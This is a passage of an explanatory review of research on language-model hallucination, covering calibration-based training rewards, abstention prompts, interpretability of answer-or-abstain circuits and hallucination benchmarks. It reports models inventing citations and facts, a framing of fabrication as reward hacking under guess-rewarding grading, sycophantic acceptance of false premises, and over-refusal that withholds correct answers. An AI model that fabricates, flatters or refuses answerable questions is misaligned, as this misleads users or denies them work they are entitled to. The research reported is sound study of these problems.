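| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

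On HotpotQA, calibration improved greatly and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the binary one, and accuracy was almost the same. Asking the model trained on binary rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

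This experiment also partly fills a gap in the theory. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives but do not separate the two empirically. Damani and colleagues changed the incentive but kept the same starting model and questions, so the difference in calibration must come mainly from the training method. However, the result is for only one small model. Outside the training data, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 21 points, which is too large for its confidence to be reliable, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

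RLCR also doesn't teach a model to abstain. The model answers every question and states its confidence as a number, and the user or another program has to decide which answers to discard. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. It still describes the binary reward as a standard choice for training models to reason.

### Penalising errors during training

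A more direct way to teach abstention is to use the confidence targets as a training reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this as the first of three strategies. For each training question, the researchers drew a target t at random between 0 and 1 and put Kalai and colleagues' instructions in the prompt, including the penalty of t/(1 − t).

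The model hallucinated less as training went on, but it did not learn to follow the target. It refused and hallucinated at much the same rates whatever target the prompt gave, and it was overconfident even when the target was at its maximum. It had apparently become more cautious in general without learning when to be cautious. Kalai and colleagues' calculation shows which behavior would earn a model the best score, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce that behavior.

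### Stating the incentives in the prompt

Zong and colleagues changed only the prompt. In their method, I-CALM, they ask the model to state its confidence and tell it that a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining if the model's confidence, p, satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means it is above 70%. The prompt also lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

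A model can reduce its errors just by refusing more questions, so the researchers added a second stage. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess. This showed how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong and how many right. The results on PopQA were:

| Model | Questions answered | Errors among answers, plain question | Errors among answers, I-CALM | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
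|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44% | 32% | 50% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68% | 52% | 69% | 20% |

All three models withheld wrong answers far more often than right ones. But more than half of the answers Llama did give were wrong, because a prompt cannot give a model knowledge it lacks.

Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method, which asks the model for its confidence and keeps only the most confident answers, as many as I-CALM keeps. They scored each method by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on average. It scored 78% higher with Llama and 16% higher with Gemini, but 8% lower with GPT-5 mini.

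The models don't seem to calculate the expected payoffs. When the researchers left out the five principles and raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, a model that maximised its payoff would have answered only when it was at least 99.4% confident. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the payoff for abstaining to 40 points should have stopped it from answering, since a correct answer still earned only 1. It became much more cautious, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. The model in the training experiment also failed to adjust to the stated target. Announced incentives can change a model's behaviour, but the stated threshold is a poor guide to how confident the model must be before it answers.

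### Do these incentives make models refuse too much?

There is evidence that careless instructions can make an assistant say "I don't know" too often to be useful. When Zong and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, while Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM reduced this problem, but GPT-5 mini and Llama still gave about a fifth fewer right answers.

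Zong and colleagues reply that answering fewer questions is the purpose of the method, as long as most of the withheld answers are wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. Losing one right answer in five may be acceptable for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Explicit targets allow for this, at least in principle, because someone who wants a best guess can set t to zero. Similarly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) penalises guessing in its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, but notes that attempts which may fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features.

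A model can also express doubt without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking the user a question. The model can also state a probability, though they admit this can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

The objection that users will dislike cautious models is harder to assess, because the training and prompting experiments above scored answers to test questions and did not measure users' reactions. Some evidence comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, which studied which outputs legal professionals prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports that hallucinations were a primary factor. But lawyers have unusually strong reasons to care about false statements, and those who dislike invented cases may also dislike refusals.

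### Have graders changed?

Harvey's findings did change one benchmark. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, introduced a set of tasks in which an AI system receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce a piece of legal work. In July, Artificial Analysis presented its own version, with 120 private tasks, in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The work passed only if it met every criterion on a list. There was no separate check for hallucinations, so an invented detail could go unpenalized if no criterion covered it.

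Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with Harvey, adds such a check. It compares each piece of work with the client's documents. Work with a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, receives no credit even if it meets every criterion. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the individual criteria, compared with 94.4% for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. With this check applied, Muse Spark's final score was 8.9%, and Astra for Law led with 20.8%.

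Other graders of the same benchmark have kept the old rule. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated in November, passes work that meets every criterion, and it lists no deduction for hallucinations. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks twelfth on this version and second on Artificial Analysis's. The two versions also use different judges and software, so the hallucination rule may explain only part of the gap in rank.

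Even the new rule gives little reward for abstaining. Suppose a task requires a contract's end date and the model is unsure of it. The model fails the task if it omits the date or guesses wrong, but it can pass if it guesses right. On required points, the main score therefore works like binary grading, and the new penalty mostly discourages unsupported additions the task didn't require. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which tolerates one or two missed criteria but still gives zero for a material hallucination. A model that omits the uncertain date can score higher on this measure than one that guesses wrong.

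## What happens inside a model that answers instead of abstaining

Rewards for guessing can explain why a model learns to answer when it lacks the information, but not what happens inside the model when it does so. A model has a basis for abstaining only if something in it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Several studies have found such a signal, even in models that go on to answer anyway.

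In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B as it processed case descriptions written by physicians. The classifier had an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it would score a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own replies caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other, but they measure different things, and the classifier had labelled examples to learn from. Still, the model's internal activity contained information about the hazards that its replies often didn't reflect.

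A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for every token. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and MLP sublayers transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A token with a higher logit is more probable, and a lead of 3 over another token makes it about 20 times as probable.

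### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied how Gemma 2, an open model from Google, handles names. The researchers asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. One pattern was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

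The researchers then strengthened or removed these patterns. When they strengthened the unknown-name pattern, the smallest Gemma 2 model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also refused to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. These additions were about twice as large as the activity they were added to, so they might show only that the pattern can force a refusal. Removing the unknown-name pattern from the model's weights gave better evidence, because the model then refused far less often. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

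The patterns came from the pretrained model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have used a recognition mechanism that already existed. The mechanism works partly through attention. When the unknown-name pattern is active, the heads that normally fetch facts about a name attend less to that name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit (a group of connected internal features) makes the model decline to answer by default, and features for known names switch that circuit off. Claude therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can happen naturally when Claude recognises a name but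 has no other information about the person, so a half-familiar name may be riskier than a completely unfamiliar one. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

### The commit-abstain margin

Unfamiliar names are only one reason a question can be unanswerable. A question about next century's wars may contain nothing but familiar words. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, therefore examined the choice between answering and abstaining more generally. They listed 17 tokens with which models begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

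Δ = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

If "Yes" has a logit of 14 and "Unfortunately" has 11, the margin is +3 and the model leans towards answering. A negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. The researchers calculated the margin before the model wrote anything, and its sign matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no known answer. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

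The margin was usually higher for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 81%, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models carry information about whether a question is answerable but fail to act on it. However, the AUROC is calculated across all the questions, so it doesn't show that a clear signal was present on the ones the models got wrong.

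### Finding the components responsible

Each attention head and MLP sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin can be split into one contribution from each. On one unanswerable question, Llama 3.2 3B had a margin of +7.94, and a single MLP sublayer contributed +8.27.

A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters to the decision, since others may offset it. The researchers therefore selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model and gave each a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They left the rest of the model unchanged and tuned all the gates together:

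1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From there, they continued with added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed shut, they labelled its component abstention-promoting.
3. They went back to the result of step 1 and continued with pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open, they labelled its component commitment-promoting.

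Components whose gates followed the pressure made little difference. The other components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers, and the rest were attention heads.

Components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention, outnumbering them in the first 60% of the layers in all ten models, although the two kinds are about equally common overall. The margin in favor of answering grows over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ends up abstaining. If the model abstains, the margin then drops sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through and then falls too little, so in this account the correction comes too late and is too weak to make the model abstain.

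The evidence for this account is mixed. A component's label depends on how its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering or abstaining. In the paper's example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled abstention-promoting, even though it favours answering in both cases.

Removing components also had unexpected effects. Removing the abstention-promoting ones switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, as expected, but in four of the ten models the switches to abstaining were more common. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining, the opposite of what was expected. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help the model tell answerable from unanswerable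 questions. Without them, the margin's AUROC fell by 17 points, compared with 7 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. The circuit clearly matters to the decision, but a contest between early commitment and late correction doesn't fully describe it.

The results of amplifying components fit the account better. Increasing the output of the commitment-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. Increasing the output of the abstention-promoting components even a thousandfold still left the model answering many unanswerable questions.

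### What the added policy improves

The researchers also trained a small neural network to read the circuit's contributions and decide whether the model should answer. On questions that they had kept out of training, it made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did:

| Average over ten models and three benchmarks | Margin alone | Added policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
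| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | about 25% |

The last figure follows from the other two, because half the questions were unanswerable. Most of the gain therefore comes from fewer needless abstentions, and the policy prevents only a small share of the unsupported answers. A stricter threshold would prevent more, but it would also decline more answerable questions. The choice of components matters, since a similar network that read random components did no better than the margin.

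Some of the errors are also debatable. One KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels it unanswerable, so Llama's "Yes" counts as a failure, though many readers would accept it. A SQuAD question asks whose key figures returned to parliament in large numbers, when the passage says that many of Labour's did not. Ministral's answer, that Labour's key figures did not return, also counts as a failure, although it partly corrects the question.

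The policy also improved decisions in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. These are probably still much smaller than the leading commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect in this way. The study leaves out wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, so it doesn't cover cases like the invented birthdays.

### A wider tendency to comply

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons, the small units that make up MLP sublayers. In six models with up to 70 billion parameters, they found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict hallucinations fairly well. When they multiplied these neurons' activity by up to three, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as a cat having feathers, to give up a correct answer when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Unsupported answers may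 therefore come partly from a general tendency to go along with the user.

The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in the pretrained versions of the models. This fits the theory that hallucination begins in pretraining.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all had a correct answer. In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of four options, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. In Phase 3, the researchers altered the internal signal, and in Phase 4 they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

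GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its Phase 1 confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, but much of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

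Abstaining raised the share of GPT-4o's answers that were right only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but 337 fewer right ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and advice that it was better to be "safe than sorry".

The causal test required access to the model's internals, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its residual stream on 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They then calculated the difference between the two groups' averages and added it to, or subtracted it from, the residual stream while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high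 confidence. The shift was at most 6% of the size of the existing activity, far smaller than in the experiment with names, which makes it more likely that the signal also influences whether the model abstains in normal use.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model uses its confidence. This division is less informative than the experiment itself because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable.

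In Phase 4, GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it didn't follow the threshold closely. When it was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. Zong and colleagues also found that models respond only loosely to stated payoffs.

The models had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2, so the experiments provide little evidence about why some models hardly ever abstain.

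### When a model is sure of a falsehood

A confidence signal is useful only if it is low when the answer is wrong. In Gemma 3 27B, the internal activity just before the answer poorly predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 59%.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why some errors are hard to detect. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" can correctly say where he studied, but the same association may lead it to name Chicago as his birthplace. To identify such errors, the researchers stopped two small models from drawing on the person or thing named in the prompt. If this changed a model's prediction a lot, they attributed a wrong answer to a strong association. Otherwise, they treated it as a largely unsupported guess.

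Inside the model, the errors from strong associations looked much like correct recall. In Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting hallucinations separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 48% to 69%, compared with 86% to 93% for the guesses. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the errors from strong associations. These errors also made up a larger share of the wrong answers where the model had more information to draw on, rising from about 1% for the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, to 29% for the most popular.

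A model can also be confident in a wrong answer when it can give the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on questions the models answered correctly when asked directly, and found that other prompts with the same meaning could produce wrong answers. Adjusting the models' internal activity reduced these errors by up to 22%, but reduced errors on questions the models could never answer by less than 8%. The models gave some of the wrong answers with high certainty, and methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on those. A rule that makes a model abstain when its confidence is low would not stop such answers.

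## How often current models hallucinate, and how it is measured

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests. Some measure recall of obscure facts from memory, some let the model search the web, and some check long answers claim by claim. Testers also divide the errors by different totals. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions in a hard knowledge test, but its hallucination rate on that test is about 57% because the rate divides those errors by a number smaller than the total number of questions.

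### Recalling facts from memory

The AA-Omniscience test measures what a model can recall without documents or a web search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or removed ambiguous ones, and tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the name of the 2020 Privy Council case that dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

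Under the prompt, the model should answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then compares each answer with the reference answer and sorts it into one of four groups. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response of "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

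Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these groups:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, which includes partially correct answers and abstentions.

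The net score deducts as much for an error as it awards for a correct answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. A model that declined every question would score zero. That would have ranked fourth among 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, because only three scored above zero.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026, without the questions that had become so easy that they no longer helped to tell models apart. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These figures are for its maximum effort setting, which makes it reason the longest before answering. The net score is the accuracy minus the percentage of incorrect answers, so 79 − 67 = 12% of the answers were incorrect. The other 9% were partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is therefore 12/21,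 or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% at the next two effort settings, so these results don't show that effort affects Fable's rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis reported 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Neither figure alone tells a user how often the model is wrong. The share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly is

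hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model with a rate of 4% is wrong on at most 4% of the questions, even if it knows none of the answers. A model with a rate of 59% is wrong on 35% of the questions if its accuracy is 40%, but on only 12% if its accuracy is 80%. A model that knows most of the answers can therefore have a high rate but make few errors, because the rate only measures how it handles the questions it can't answer.

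Claude 4.1 Opus led the original test in 2025 with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, so about 31% of its answers were incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, reports a hallucination rate of 48% for the model. Fable, a leading model of 2026, probably has a higher hallucination rate, but its share of incorrect answers is less than half as large, even though version 1.1 of the test no longer includes the easiest questions.

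Conversely, a model that knows very little can have a low rate if it declines nearly every question. This probably explains why LFM3-1.7B, tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. People who rely on a model's answers may care more about the share of those answers that are wrong. For Fable, that share is 12% to 13%, depending on how many of the remaining 9% were abstentions.

Developers could train their models on the 600 original questions that Artificial Analysis has published, but there is no sign that this has distorted the ranking. When version 1.1 came out, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

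### Checking long answers claim by claim

People also use chatbots for long explanations, which may be right in some places and wrong in others. HalluHard (Fan et al., February 2026) measures errors in conversations that contain such answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. The tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim.

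The judge, which is based on GPT-5-mini, works in four steps:

1. It extracts individual claims and their citations from the answer.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDF files and selects the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described (reference grounding) and whether the source supports the claim (content grounding). If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

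Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge reads each one as a whole and looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands. An answer that contains even one of these counts as a hallucination.

Checking everything would have been expensive. Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, with up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, and all 200 programming conversations. They found these hallucination rates for two of the strongest models of late 2025:

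| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The best-known results are the averages for Opus, about 60% without search and 30% with it. They combine the share of faulty claims in three fields with the share of faulty answers in programming. If programming is excluded, the averages are 71% without search and 31% with it.

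The test counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support all of it. In the legal questions, a wrong year or page number in the citation is enough. The test measures whether a reader could rely on the citations, which is a stricter standard than whether the claims are true, so these rates don't mean that a third or more of what the models wrote was false.

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and the models repeated some of their earlier mistakes. On the research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later, depending on the model. In programming, hallucination rates fell. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the way these conversations begin with a broad request and then narrow to a specific fix, which leaves less room for invention.

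A separate experiment used 350 short questions to compare obscure facts with invented ones. The models often declined to describe a painting or paper that didn't exist, but they were more likely to make something up about a real one that few people had heard of. This matches the evidence from Claude's internals, where a half-familiar name can switch off the tendency to decline.

### What web search fixes and what it leaves

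Web search helps most when the answer is a single fact that some web page states plainly. SimpleQA consists of short questions like this, each with one undisputed answer. GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of them correctly, according to Fan and colleagues, who also cite an estimate that about 3% of the questions or their reference answers are faulty. These faults may therefore account for much of the remaining 4.9%, and SimpleQA scores no longer distinguish between good models that have web search.

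Search can also make up for what a model doesn't remember. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports separate scores for answering from memory and with web search. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%, a gap of 46 points. With search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, a gap of 11 points. The two parts of the benchmark test different skills, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

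When an answer needs more than one fact, search prevents most faulty references but still leaves many claims that the cited source doesn't support. On HalluHard's research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

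A likely reason is that the models could find research papers but couldn't open the PDFs, so they filled in the details without reading the papers. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedias and similar pages, which are easier to open. Opus's better result may therefore partly reflect its choice of sources, and a reader who needs the original research might not prefer Opus.

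Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, rather than the language model, to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, examined 100 references from tools of this type and concluded that they almost never invent one. However, the tools copied small errors from the databases they searched, and they sometimes cited real papers for claims that those papers don't support. Checking that a paper exists doesn't catch unsupported claims, because someone or something has to read the paper to find them.

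Search helped much less with legal questions. Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues assessed the reliability of leading legal research tools. On these questions, general-purpose models with web search still hallucinated about a third of their claims. GPT-5.2 did two percentage points worse with search than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues didn't test any specialised legal tools, so the result doesn't show how those tools perform today.

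### Tests in which every fact is known

Nobody has a complete record of the real world to check answers against. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking models about small worlds for which a program holds the full record. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts that record, and every answer is scored by fixed rules, without a model judge.

The benchmark has three settings. The first is a grid of rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods, with 839 questions. The second has 350 questions about chess positions. The third uses logs of an AI agent's work on a Linux computer and has 529 questions about the files and commands in them. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, had these hallucination rates:

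| What the question requires | Grid | Chess | Computer logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier events | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

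The model almost never misread the information it was given. In the grid, it had trouble predicting events, such as how fire or water would spread. With the computer logs, about three quarters of its errors were definite answers to questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.4 wrote these questions and rated how clear their answers were, so a few of the errors may come from faulty questions.

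GPT-5.5 recognised missing evidence well in the grid but poorly in the logs, which are up to 60,000 characters long. Abstaining is apparently harder when the context is long and realistic. A good result on a simple test of abstention may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.5's error rate in chess was 0.3% with reasoning and 48.3% without it, although the models without reasoning also had far less space to work out their answers. But on questions about causes and effects in the grid, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 20.1% to 25.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a model has to simulate events, more reasoning gives it more chances to invent a plausible but wrong intermediate step.

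Even correct information in the prompt could increase hallucination. On one level of the grid, Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 42.0% of questions when there was an accurate notice board and on 28.4% when there was none. This is only one level of a game, but it is a reason to test whether added text improves a model's answers before relying on retrieval.

### How quickly the results go out of date

Widely repeated claims about hallucination often come from tests of models that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they used the same set-up on every model, fitted a trend in the effect by release date, and compared the estimated effect in September 2026 with the original effect. They classed a finding as expired if no more than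 a fifth of the original effect remained.

By this standard, 44% of the findings had expired and another 34% had weakened. Only 16% persisted, and 6% had become stronger.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and these rarely made up a citation. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate for today's leading models as at or near zero. The 2023 finding now counts as expired, but some models still invent references. The threshold for expiry is also fairly generous, at a fifth of the original rate, which here is 11%.

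Models hallucinate about niche subjects and invent software packages less often than they did, but they still do both. The remaining errors fit the theory that models make more errors on facts that are rare in their training data. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results. A paper's title appears in many places online, while its details may appear only in the paper itself. Better models have mostly stopped inventing titles but may still be wrong about what a paper found.

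Academic publishing is slow compared with these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the tested models had a median age of 474 days, or nearly 16 months, when the results came out. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had disappeared or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. A typical comparison may therefore describe behaviour that has already changed. The same caution applies to HalluHard's figures, because the models in the table above are now about a year old.

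### Why the tests disagree

Hallucination rates depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. On LongFact, which requires long answers about topics with extensive online coverage, rates for the GPT-5 family were as low as about 1% without web search, according to Fan and colleagues. On HalluHard, where half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations, GPT-5 averaged 64.8% with reasoning and 71.8% without it. The benchmarks also apply different standards, since LongFact's usual judge checks claims against search results, while HalluHard's checks them against the cited source.

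Artificial Analysis also chose questions that are hard for leading models, so Fable's 12% does not estimate how often it is wrong in everyday use, where many questions are much easier. Such a test is better for comparing models than for predicting how many errors a particular group of users will see. To predict that, a team needs questions similar to those its users ask.

The tests also differ in which errors they count as hallucinations. Many of the mistakes in HalluWorld's grid are failures to predict what will happen next. Liu and colleagues call these hallucinations because they contradict the facts of the simulated world, but Fan and colleagues would treat at least some of them as reasoning errors and leave them out. A model could therefore improve on one test but not the other without either result being wrong.

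Finally, the judges make mistakes. Their task is easiest when they have a reference answer, as in AA-Omniscience, and only need to decide whether two short answers match. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models. Judging a claim without a reference answer is much harder. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models tried to predict how PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated more than 6,000 political claims on a six-label scale. As the title indicates, the models did poorly, but giving them selected evidence can help.

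Models also disagree with one another. The fact-checking company Lenz asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false, and they were unanimous on only 33%. On half of the remaining claims, at least two models were more than one step apart on the scale, such as true and misleading. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that a single model isn't enough, and people also disagree about claims that are partly true. Still, a hallucination rate could change considerably if testers used a different model as the judge.

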